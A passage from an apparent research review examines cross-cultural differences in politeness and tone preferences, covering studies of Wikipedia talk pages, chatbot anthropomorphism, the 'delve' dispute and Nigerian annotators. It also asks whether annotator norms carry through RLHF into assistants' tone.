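A polite word in one language can have a rude counterpart in another, even where grammar leaves a choice open. In *Comparing Styles across Languages*, Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023) looked for such words in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They collected comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles, and used only articles that exist in all four languages so that the topics would be similar. The dataset has 22,800 snippets of two or three sentences, 5,700 per language. Three native speakers rated each snippet on a five-point scale from rude (−2) to polite (2).

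The researchers then trained a separate model for each language to predict the ratings. They estimated how much each word raised or lowered the predicted rating using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the words that produced it. Averaging these estimates over groups of words and types of sentence gave the following pattern.

| Feature | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
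| Thanks and apologies | Polite | Polite | Polite | Polite |
| "Please" | Not polite | Not polite | Not polite | Strongly polite |
| In-group words such as "mate" | Rude | – | Rude | Polite |
| Approving words such as "good" and "great" | Polite | Polite | Slightly rude | Polite |
| "By the way" | Polite | Rude | Rude | Polite |
| Yes/no questions | Polite | Mildly rude | Rude | Mildly rude |

The words stand for groups of equivalents in each language, and the dash marks a result that the researchers do not discuss.

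The way editors use "please" helps explain the seemingly odd result for that word. One English comment that annotators rated as quite rude complained that a subject had been "debated to death" and then told the reader to please consult the archives. In Blum-Kulka's experiments, half of the respondents thought that "can you open the window" could be either a question or a request, but all of them took it as a request once she added "please". The word makes the demand plainer, and in a quarrel a plain demand can sound like an order. Dropping "please" would not necessarily make an assistant politer in English.

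The result for yes/no questions is less certain, because Havaldar and colleagues identified these questions by machine-translating every comment into English and running an English classifier on the translations. The models' predictions also correlated with people's ratings of unseen comments at about 0.65, so they explained a little over 40% of the variation in those ratings. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other language models, the same features came out as polite or rude, though their strength varied. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one model, but all the models learned from the same ratings.

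Agreement on those ratings was low, averaging 0.186 on Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 at chance level. An earlier English collection scored 0.153 when converted to the same scale, so low agreement seems normal for politeness. Average ratings are also hard to compare across languages, because different people rated each language. Japanese comments averaged 0.33 and Chinese ones −0.12, which could mean that Japanese editors are politer, that Japanese annotators are more lenient, or both.

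The researchers also give an example relevant to translated preference data, an English comment that thanks another editor, questions whether spiders are insects and asks the editor to stop editing as soon as possible. Their model rated a direct Chinese translation as impolite, but not the original. A bilingual speaker agreed that the instruction to stop sounded more aggressive in Chinese. One sentence and one speaker are not much evidence, but in this example translation changed the comment's politeness, which is what the annotators were judging.

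### One weak business plan under three norms

Suppose a user asks an assistant to assess a plan for a café. The café needs 200 customers a day to cover its rent but would probably get about 80 on this street, so it would lose money there. These invented answers convey that conclusion under three norms.

| Norm | Answer |
|---|---|
| Sincerity, as in *dugri* talk | "This plan doesn't work. You need 200 customers a day to cover the rent and the street will give you about 80. You'd lose money here." |
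| Negative politeness, common in English | "I'm sorry to say I don't think the plan works as it stands. It needs 200 customers a day to cover the rent, and the street is likely to bring about 80, so you'd lose money here. Could you look at other sites?" |
| Deference to the user's standing | "Thank you for letting me read your plan. May I raise one concern? Covering the rent takes 200 customers a day, and the street is likely to bring about 80. In this location the café would lose money." |

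All three answers contain the same two figures and the same conclusion. Where sincerity is the norm, the first answer may need no softening because the criticism counts as a sign of good faith, but a user who expects negative politeness may hear contempt in it. The third only approximates deference. In Japanese, verb endings would express some of that deference, and a translator who also kept the extra English sentences could make the answer sound servile.

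The case also shows that tone can change what an answer conveys. If an answer called the plan ambitious and added that a busier street might suit it even better, a user accustomed to hints might recognize the criticism, while another might miss it and sign the lease. The phrase "I don't think" carries a similar but smaller risk, because it can express courtesy or real doubt. If the figures are solid, a user who takes the phrase literally will underestimate how certain the verdict is. Enthusiasm can also mislead, since a reply that opens by calling the café an exciting idea may seem merely friendly to one reader and like approval to another.

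An annotator comparing these answers would therefore have to decide whether a softer version had changed the tone or the meaning. Studies that count hedges or polite words can't show which, because the same words can change either.

### Countries are a poor guide to individuals

Writers often explain such differences with national labels. The anthropologist Edward Hall described some cultures as high-context, meaning that speakers leave much unsaid and rely on shared understanding. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on traits such as power distance, which is roughly how strong and accepted a society's hierarchy is. Havaldar and colleagues cite both ideas as reasons to expect differences in style, but their study measures neither.

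Hofstede's original scores are country averages from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. The questions were largely about work, and Hofstede warned against applying the scores to individuals. Hall's labels are even less precise, since he did not give countries measured scores. A developer cannot use either source to determine how a particular user in Seoul or São Paulo would like to hear bad news.

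Researchers can also use the labels to explain opposite results. Accounts of high-context cultures link close-knit groups with indirect speech, because members can rely on shared context. The study of Persian requests that Tatton cites linked a strong group mentality with direct speech, because members can assume that others will comply. Either account may be right in its own case, but a trait that predicts both direct and indirect speech is of little use for choosing an assistant's tone.

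Even when two languages differ in their average ratings, the ratings of individual comments overlap a great deal. The largest gap in the talk-page ratings was between Japanese and Chinese. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Japanese comment would have scored higher than a randomly chosen Chinese one about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This comparison covers only comments written on the same website for the same purpose.

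Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that politeness probably differs between Spain and Mexico, although their Spanish data doesn't distinguish the two countries. They add that "bro" can insult a stranger and express affection to a friend. That difference depends on the relationship between the two people, and no national score measures it.

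## Whether people from different cultures want different tones from an assistant

A narrow pool of annotators can distort an assistant's tone only if people outside the pool would have chosen differently. Languages differ in how their speakers make requests and show courtesy, but these differences don't establish what people want from an assistant, because they may want one manner from a colleague and another from software. An ideal test would show people in several countries the same answer in two tones, in their own language, and record which they chose. Few studies come close, and most of the evidence concerns related questions, such as how offensive a comment is or how human a chatbot seems.

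### The same English words judged in different countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. Regional averages ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the "Sinosphere", which includes China, to 1.19 in Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language, so annotation guidelines may also narrow cultural differences in preference data without removing them.

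Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variation in ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to country and 0.7% to region. The country figure probably understates cultural disagreement because it reflects how harshly people in a country rate comments on average. If readers in Pakistan and Britain disagreed sharply about the abbreviation that is a slur only in Britain, but agreed about everything else, their average ratings would hardly differ.

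Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States judge whether each of 1,580 posts was hateful. They took the majority answer as each country's verdict. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

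Some of this disagreement would arise between any two groups of five people, so the researchers also drew random groups, ignoring nationality, from the 25 people who had judged each post. They did this 100,000 times. Pairs of countries agreed less often than the random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. With 1,580 posts, one standard deviation is at most about one percentage point, so the random groups must have agreed on no more than about 81% of posts. Grouping people by nationality therefore added at most two or three points to a disagreement rate that was already close to 20%.

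Lee and colleagues traced most disagreements to differences in how annotators interpreted sarcasm and in their views on divisive topics. Sarcasm is a matter of tone, so people in different countries can interpret the same English sentence differently. But both studies concern hostility between strangers online, and an assistant's reply that nobody finds offensive may still seem cold to some readers.

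### What people say they want from AI

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 116 Chinese, 105 African American and 127 European American participants for *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. Each participant read about an imagined AI system, such as one that manages a home or monitors wildlife, and chose between paired descriptions of an ideal version.

| Preferred an AI that | Chinese | African American | European American |
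|---|---|---|---|
| Has feelings and emotions | 82% | 44% | 24% |
| Maintains a personal connection with people | 66% | 36% | 21% |
| Behaves differently in different situations | 89% | 40% | 33% |

Participants also rated how important it is to feel connected with an AI. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.81 for Chinese participants, 3.13 for African Americans and 2.61 for European Americans. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The gap between the two American groups was about three-quarters as large as the gap between African American and Chinese participants, so the preferences of an annotator pool described only as "American" could vary with its ethnic makeup.

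These answers are indirect evidence about tone. The participants didn't use a chatbot, and someone who would like an AI to have feelings might still want short, plain replies from it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the stated preferences predict how people behave with real systems.

In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), Japanese and American respondents wrote imagined conversations with a voice assistant. When the scenario involved advice, 11 of 21 Americans had the assistant ask questions, compared with 9 of 50 Japanese respondents, though these samples are small. An assistant that asks questions before advising might seem attentive to some users and slow to others.

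The tone people want can also vary with the task and from person to person. Office workers surveyed for *Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (2024) wanted a functional, direct style for coding, while some said strong empathy could help with stress or personal matters. Others rejected any empathy from a chatbot because they considered it insincere.

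### A more humanlike chatbot in ten countries

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had people use a chatbot before judging it. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. The first experiment had 1,100 participants: 200 in the United States and 100 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea. Participants chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. Americans and Nigerians used English, Indians used Hindi, Egyptians used Arabic, and the others used their country's main language. The developers' instructions to the chatbot were always in English.

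Participants rated the chatbot on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike. The average was 3.98 in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Some of this gap may arise because people in some countries choose high ratings more readily, whatever the question. Overall, 76.2% of participants said they would prefer a more humanlike AI, but they rarely mentioned warmth when asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not. The flow of the conversation was mentioned by 32.1%, empathy by 5.5% and warmth by fewer than 0.5%.

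The second experiment compared versions of the chatbot within each country, which largely avoids the problem of survey habits. It had 2,400 participants, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers varied two sets of features independently, making four versions:

- **Design characteristics.** In the humanlike setting, the chatbot varied the speed and length of its replies, used colloquialisms and emojis, and had a human icon and a local first name. In the other setting it had a robot icon and a neutral, consistent style.
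- **Conversational sociability.** In the humanlike setting, the chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In the other it kept to facts and the task.

Participants rated the version with both humanlike settings 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). Design characteristics alone raised the rating by 0.20 points and sociability alone by 0.18. The paper's abstract reports an increase in all sampled countries, but the effect of the combined version was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, not in Egypt, India or Japan.

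Users of the most humanlike version sent more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not trust it more. In a game that measured trust, participants could send up to 100 points to the AI, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. The average amounts sent to the most and least humanlike versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations.

The overall results mask some differences between countries. When the AI was more humanlike, Brazilians engaged with it more, reported trusting it more, and were more inclined to use it again and see it as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust and were less inclined to use the AI again or see it as a friend, but only when it had humanlike design characteristics without added sociability.

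The Japanese result therefore doesn't show that Japanese users dislike warmth. The version they reacted against used emojis, casual language and a human name, but its manner was factual. They may have disliked the casual register, particularly if it led the chatbot to use plain verb endings with a stranger. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that such features may strike Japanese users as performative or manipulative.

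With only about 100 users per country for each version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five would appear significant by chance even if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers call the country results exploratory, and confirming the Brazilian and Japanese patterns would take a larger study.

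Studies of robots have found similar differences, though some results conflict. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) describes one study in which more humanlike robots appealed more to Americans and less to Japanese participants, and another in which greater human-likeness made Americans less comfortable but did not affect Japanese participants. It also cites an experiment in which Germans preferred a robot to disagree explicitly, while Chinese participants preferred it to disagree implicitly. In *Walking in the uncanny valley*, Japanese participants found robots that showed emotion at a natural intensity more attractive than robots that exaggerated it.

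People from different cultures may also perceive different amounts of warmth in the same behaviour. Chinese participants in *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* rated a service robot as warmer than American participants did, but no more competent. So two groups could want the same amount of warmth from an assistant but need different wording to perceive it.

### A deliberative chatbot in the United States and Latin America

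In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans but fails*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 316 Americans and 289 people from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua talk with Llama, Meta's openly available model. They discussed contentious subjects, such as abortion and genetically modified crops, in their own language. Two versions of the chatbot were deliberative and presented the pros and cons that different people in a country see in an issue. Only one of these was culturally matched to the participant. A third version stubbornly defended one opinion. Participants rated the replies with emojis during 10 to 15 rounds and completed a questionnaire on intercultural empathy before and after.

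Americans benefited indirectly. Those who talked to the unmatched deliberative chatbot reacted more positively during the conversation, and this positive emotion was associated with greater empathy. The estimated indirect effect was 0.038 through emotion (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.073) and 0.053 through satisfaction with the chatbot. The Latin American estimates were 0.013 and −0.001, neither clearly different from zero. The two groups' emotion estimates differ by only 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.022, so that difference could easily be due to chance, while the difference in satisfaction is less likely to be.

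Villanueva and colleagues suspect poor cultural fit because Latin American participants tagged replies as "disrespectful" more often than Americans did, whichever version of the chatbot they used. Latin Americans were also more likely to find that the chatbot lacked cultural knowledge, even when it was instructed to represent their own country. The researchers mainly blame gaps in cultural knowledge, which they trace to training text that is about 95% English.

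The participants' comments fit this explanation better than one based on tone. A Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and access to foreign markets. A Brazilian complained of a lack of knowledge and said a reply read like an essay for the national school exam, which could be a criticism of register as well as content. Cultural fit probably isn't the whole explanation either, since the Americans' gains came from the version not matched to their culture. The researchers varied whose views the chatbot presented and whether it was open to other opinions, but didn't vary politeness or warmth separately, so the experiment can't show whether a different tone would have helped.

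### Writing emails from direct and apologetic drafts

One experiment gave people in two countries text in two tones, but the text was email drafts for someone else to read. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied 86 Japanese and 89 American workers. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one unaided, one with a direct AI draft available and one with an indirect, more apologetic draft available. In the emails, they asked a favour, disagreed or refused a task. When writing unaided, the Japanese participants apologised more and used more polite forms of request than the Americans.

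When a draft was available, participants' emails moved towards its style. The direct draft changed Japanese participants' emails more than the apologetic one did, and the reverse was true of Americans. Light editing could produce this pattern whatever style people wanted, because a draft in an unfamiliar style differs more from what they would have written alone. The emails written without a draft are therefore better evidence of preference, and they show that the two groups choose different styles for themselves.

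The drafts differed in content as well as tone. In the English versions of a request for leave, the direct draft asks for Wednesday to Friday, and the apologetic one for Thursday evening to Sunday. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts for their strong contrast in style, so everyday drafts might change people's emails less. More importantly, these emails go to a boss under the user's own name. Someone who wants deferential wording in such an email may still want the assistant to give them blunt advice.

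### Differences between countries and within them

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States and six Western European countries about using chatbots for emotional support. The share who had done so ranged from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in Britain. British and American users were the most positive about it. But after adjustment for characteristics such as age and religion, country accounted for only 4.2% to 6.1% of the remaining variation in attitudes. The paper concludes that demographics drive most of the variation, but this figure can't show that, because the rest also includes every difference between people of the same age, religion and income.

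| What people judged | Study | Variation linked to country or cultural group |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of English comments | Davani and colleagues | 2.9% country, 0.7% region |
| Chatbots for emotional support | Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 4.2% to 6.1% |
| How humanlike a chatbot seemed | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | About 7% |
| Importance of connection with AI | Ge and colleagues | 17% |

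The 7% was calculated from the averages and spreads of the two clusters of countries in the first experiment. The studies measured variation in different ways, so only large differences between the rows are meaningful. The highest share comes from a question about an imagined ideal, put to groups the researchers expected to differ. Even on that question, if the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen European American would have rated connection higher than a randomly chosen Chinese participant about one time in five.

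Training can turn a small national difference in preference into a large difference in tone. Suppose country accounts for 3% of the variation in how much people like a warmer reply, and opinion across all countries is evenly split. About 57% of people would choose the warmer reply in a country one standard deviation above the average, and about 43% in a country one standard deviation below. If the penalty constant β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, an assistant trained on the first country's choices would be warm about 94% of the time, and one trained on the second's about 6%.

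If 70% of people overall preferred the warmer reply, the same national difference would hardly matter, because a clear majority in both countries would still prefer warmth and both assistants would almost always be warm. The harm from a narrow pool therefore depends on how evenly a particular choice of tone divides people, which none of these studies measured across many countries. Even an assistant matched to each country's majority would suit many people badly. In the example, 43% of people in the first country would prefer the plainer reply but almost never receive it.

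### Which preferences reach the training data

Researchers have measured preferences by asking people what they want, collecting ratings after use, and having people choose between alternatives. No study reviewed here used all three methods to measure tone preferences in the same participants, and Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey was about values rather than tone. Partial comparisons suggest that the methods can give different results. In the first ten-country experiment, three-quarters of participants asked for a more humanlike AI, but in the second, people who received one did not trust it more.

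Satisfaction and usefulness can also diverge. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people used either a friendly or a direct chatbot to find an embassy on a map. Users of the friendly one were more satisfied with the communication, and more of them succeeded, but people who read written instructions did best. The friendly chatbot also repeated instructions and added local tips, so tone was not the only difference between the two chatbots.

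The parts of a draft that people keep are an even weaker guide to their preferences. Participants in the email experiment kept some of a draft's style even when it went against their own habits, so a developer who treated an accepted draft as approval could record a preference that the user does not have.

Preference data mostly record choices between alternatives, which makes cultures easier to compare because even people who rate everything highly have to pick one answer. But other qualities can outweigh tone in that choice. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), annotators choosing between human-written morals for stories favoured those from their own culture, but they preferred AI-written morals to human ones in every condition, even though the AI morals varied less between languages. The study concerns content, but an annotator could make the same trade-off with tone, choosing a fluent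 answer in a foreign tone over a clumsy one in a familiar tone, and the dataset would then record a preference for the foreign tone.

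## Whether annotators' norms cause the tone assistants have

People in different cultures could want different tones from an assistant without annotators being the reason that assistants sound as they do. Tracing the tone to the annotators requires four things to be true:

1. Annotators share norms of tone that many users do not.
2. They apply those norms when choosing between answers, even where the guidelines tell them to judge something else.
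3. The reward model learns to score answers by those norms.
4. Training for a higher score strengthens the norms until they shape most of what the assistant writes.

The claim that training strengthens annotators' preferences has the best support, because it follows from the formula for the optimum of RLHF. There is also some direct evidence for stylistic preferences. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) cites research on bold type and emojis in which slight differences in preferences led to large differences in a model's behaviour. It is less clear that annotators share distinctive norms, since country usually explains only a few per cent of the variation in what people like. Researchers know least about whether annotators apply their own norms when instructions tell them otherwise. No experiment reviewed here traces a cultural norm of tone from the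 annotators to the finished assistant.

### Overused words and the people who might have rewarded them

Juzek and Ward studied vocabulary, which is part of tone insofar as a word like "underscore" makes an answer more formal without changing what it claims. They compared two versions of Llama 3.2, a small Meta model. Base is the pretrained model, and Instruct is the version Meta trained further with demonstrations and preferences. The researchers took 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before assistants were widely used, had both models continue the first half of each, and counted the words in the results.

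Instruct used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with about four times for Base. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million. Juzek and Ward report this as an increase of over 8,000%, but Base can have used the word only once or twice in the whole sample, so the percentage is very imprecise. The overall pattern is more reliable. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more frequent in Instruct's output than in the abstracts' real second halves.

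This places the change after pretraining but doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because Instruct also went through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward set these aside because neither is known to cause overuse. They then tested directly whether people prefer text with more of the suspect words.

For this they had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded any that contained words already well known as signs of AI writing, such as "delve". They scored the remaining versions by how many suspect words each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more. They then paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of the same abstract, which gave them 30 pairs in which the two versions were nearly equal in length.

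The participants were 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is official or widely used, about 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. Their only task was to say which of two summaries they preferred overall, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when guidelines direct annotators to judge by something other than their own preference. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 people, most of them for failing an attention check, and kept 4,039 choices.

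Participants chose the version with more suspect words 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.10. If a model initially produced both versions equally often, training could raise the share with more suspect words to 72% with the penalty constant β at 0.1, and to 99% at InstructGPT's value of 0.02. Training could therefore make a preference obvious in the assistant even if it was too weak to notice in the annotators.

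The 52.4% is less secure than it looks. The main test (p < 0.01) treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for repeated choices by the same people and about the same pairs. It gave the same estimate with a z-score of 33.2, which is so large that it must measure the distance from zero rather than from the 50% expected of indifferent participants. That implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a gap that chance could produce.

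"Nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. It had the largest increase of any word, yet when the higher-scoring version in a pair contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does. If participants had learned to associate it with chatbots, their choices are a poor guide to those of annotators who worked before chatbots made the word conspicuous.

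The experiment had no British or American group, so it can't show that African annotators differ from anyone else. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, region, dialect or the task explains the preference. Wherever they live, people skimming unfamiliar science may take elevated vocabulary as a sign of quality. The study modestly supports the idea that human feedback encourages these words, but it provides no evidence that a particular culture is responsible.

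### The dispute over "delve"

The press had already linked assistants' word choice to annotators' culture. On 7 April 2024, according to Techpoint Africa's *3 reasons Africa needs its own AI strategy*, the investor Paul Graham posted that an email containing "delve" must have been written with AI's help. Many Africans, mostly Nigerians, answered that they often used the word. Nine days later, Hern (2024) offered an explanation for the overlap in the *Guardian* column *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. Hern argued that AI companies often outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. If "delve" is ordinary in Nigerian formal writing, annotators there may have rewarded answers that used it.

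*Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes a version of this theory that doesn't involve annotators. Models learn from almost the entire internet, so a regional usage in that text could spread to the answers that all users get.

The African writers who responded mostly defended their English against Graham. Pulse Nigeria reported that critics called him naive about how people use English as a second language, and Afrocritik described a "new paranoia" about detecting AI writing. Flaming Hydra's *Delving Into Reader's Digest* mentions the influence of print culture on Nigerian English and the country's "famous predilection" for ostentatious language. These replies are good evidence that "delve" is familiar in Nigeria, but they don't show how much more common it is there, or that Nigerian annotators caused ChatGPT to use it.

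The evidence from word counts is mixed. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and whose frequency in medical abstracts had jumped without another explanation. They searched for these words in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and found no variety that used them especially often. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked at "delve" separately and found it about four times as common in a Nigerian corpus as in an American one. But the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs containing "delve", which could come from as few as three uses of the word.

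Juzek and Ward's earlier paper also includes an experiment in which 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Overall they showed no significant preference, and they tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. "Delve" was already notorious by then, so this is weak evidence about annotators in 2022. It's also uncertain whether Nigerians judged many of the relevant answers. In OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's annotators, the largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis. The Nigerian explanation remains plausible, but the only evidence for it is a handful of words.

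### Contractions before and after an annotation platform left Nigeria

Chooi also came closest to testing whether one national group of annotators affects a model's style. Between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the data company Scale AI shut off access in Nigeria to its annotation platform, Remotasks. If Meta used Scale AI's workers, Nigerians could have helped train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1.

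Chooi had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer two standard sets of prompts and counted every pair of adjacent words in the answers. Chooi then measured how far each model's word pairs were from those in Nigerian and American corpora, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The two base models were similar in how close they were to Nigerian English relative to American English. After tuning, Llama 2 had moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it.

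Part of the difference is in tone. Tuned Llama 2 favoured "it is" and "is not", while tuned Llama 3.1 favoured "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects the full forms with the English used in Nigeria, where formality signals education and many people learn the language at school rather than at home. Young Nigerians may be less formal than this suggests. In a survey Chooi cites, 87% of students at one Nigerian college used contractions in their writing.

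The corpora may account for the result. The Nigerian one contains only written English, while the American one also includes speech and fiction, where contractions are common. Any model that became more formal would therefore seem to move towards Nigerian English, wherever its annotators lived. Chooi answers that if tuning generally made models more formal, it would have affected Llama 3.1 too. That is fair, but Meta could also have changed its demonstrations or guidelines between the two models. It is also not known whether Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Chooi infers that they did from Scale AI's position in the industry and Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company.

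"Delve" doesn't follow the same pattern. If Nigerian annotators had taught Llama 2 the word, Llama 3.1 should use it less, but in samples of similar size, the tuned Llama 3.1 produced 12 word pairs containing it and the tuned Llama 2 produced 7. The increase from the base model was larger for Llama 2, a factor of eight compared with six for Llama 3.1. However, the base models produced only one such pair for Llama 2 and two for Llama 3.1, and Chooi considers the counts too small to decide the matter.

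### A reward model's favourite countries

Researchers sometimes cite an earlier experiment as evidence that annotators' cultural preferences carry over to the assistant. In 2024, Ryan and colleagues had the reward model behind Starling score answers to "Where are you from?" of the form "I am from [country]". It gave higher scores to English-speaking Western countries and lower scores to countries in the Middle East and Africa. On a broader set of questions, its ranking of countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll.

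This reward model had learned from GPT-4, so its scores aren't evidence of what human annotators preferred. The assistant trained with it kept a ranking close to that of other models built on the same base, and Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that seldom come up during training. An assistant might never discuss which country has the best flag during training, but every answer it gives has a tone, so the reward model's influence on tone wouldn't be limited in this way.

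The same research measured how tuning affected users of different English dialects. The models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word and another guesses it, and then had to name the word. Before tuning, accuracy was about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, another open model, with little difference between dialects. After tuning, the gap between dialects reached 17 percentage points. Most of the gap appeared when developers trained Mistral on demonstrations, before any preference tuning.

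| Model trained on demonstrations | Gain for American English | Gain for Nigerian English | Gain for Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 points | 20.3 points | 15.2 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 points | 27.9 points | 20.3 points |

Preference tuning then had a much smaller effect. It significantly improved the result for American English in Zephyr, which is based on Mistral SFT, but made no significant difference in Starling, which is based on OpenChat.

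Ryan and colleagues also tested nine other languages. Tuning improved reading comprehension in most of them and never reduced it significantly. Results varied more when the models had to find answers in a passage. Two of the four chat models improved in most languages, while Zephyr, whose demonstrations were 99.9% English, got worse in six of the nine.

Llama 2's answers moved about two to six points towards American opinion, relative to opinion in Nigeria, Jordan and China. Before tuning, they were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, and afterwards they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. They were already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and the gap grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China.

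These results show that tuning can treat groups of users unequally without anyone intending it. But they concern comprehension and values, not tone. A model could understand Nigerian speakers less well and still address them in the tone they want.

### Ordinary conversations from four countries

In one small experiment, published as a forum post, researchers trained models on choices made by people in different countries. The data came from PRISM, whose participants talked with several models and scored the answers. The researchers left out conversations about values and controversies to test whether neutral conversations carry cultural traits. They selected about 600 pairs of answers from each of Britain, Chile, Mexico and the United States, then used DPO to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, on each country's pairs.

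None of the four models was reliably closer to opinion in its own country. All four were closer to British and American opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, as one might expect if the base model had already determined the opinions they express.

The researchers compared the style of only the American and British models, using 290 answers to 30 neutral prompts. Three of 22 features differed reliably. The American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one asked more questions. Chance alone would produce about one such difference among 22 features. A classifier correctly identified which model wrote an answer 52.7% of the time, which the post describes as significantly better than chance. But 150 of the 290 answers came from the American model, so always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7% of the time.

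With only one model per country, even a real difference could come from random variation in training. It could also come from the subjects participants chose, because they judged answers to their own prompts. The experiment is equally weak evidence that culture doesn't transfer. Six hundred pairs may be too few to teach a model much, and the style test omitted Chile and Mexico, where preferences might have differed more from American ones.

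### Other sources of an assistant's manner

Pretraining supplies the tones an assistant can adopt, but word frequencies in ordinary text don't seem to explain which words it overuses. Juzek and Ward (2024) found that ChatGPT used its favourite words far more often than news text, Wikipedia or scientific abstracts do. They also measured how well Llama 2 predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts, using entropy per word, which is lower for more predictable text. Between the base model and the chat model, entropy fell from 1.62 to 1.05 for human abstracts and further, from 1.63 to 0.89, for ChatGPT's. Llama's tuning therefore brought it closer to ChatGPT's prose, though the cause could be demonstrations, preferences or both.

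Demonstrations may affect tone as much as preferences do, and they also mattered for the gap between dialects. OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers for InstructGPT before ranking any, so someone who avoided contractions could have passed that habit on to the model, whatever anyone preferred in a comparison. The annotators' norms would still be the cause, but collecting preferences from a wider pool of people wouldn't remove the habit.

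AI feedback passes on another model's preferences, and some developers also shape a model's manner directly. In character training, which Anthropic has described for Claude, the developer writes down traits such as curiosity or warmth and trains the model to give answers that show them. A warm tone may then be the developer's choice, and so little evidence of the annotators' norms. Anthropic also uses a constitution, a written set of principles that the model uses to assess and revise its own answers. A constitution can reflect its writers' culture, as guidelines for annotators can.

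*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared how Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, answered 55 World Values Survey questions with the average answers in 90 countries. The questions were those on which countries differ most, including ones about homosexuality, religion and military rule. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, so Claude's values were not simply those of the average American.

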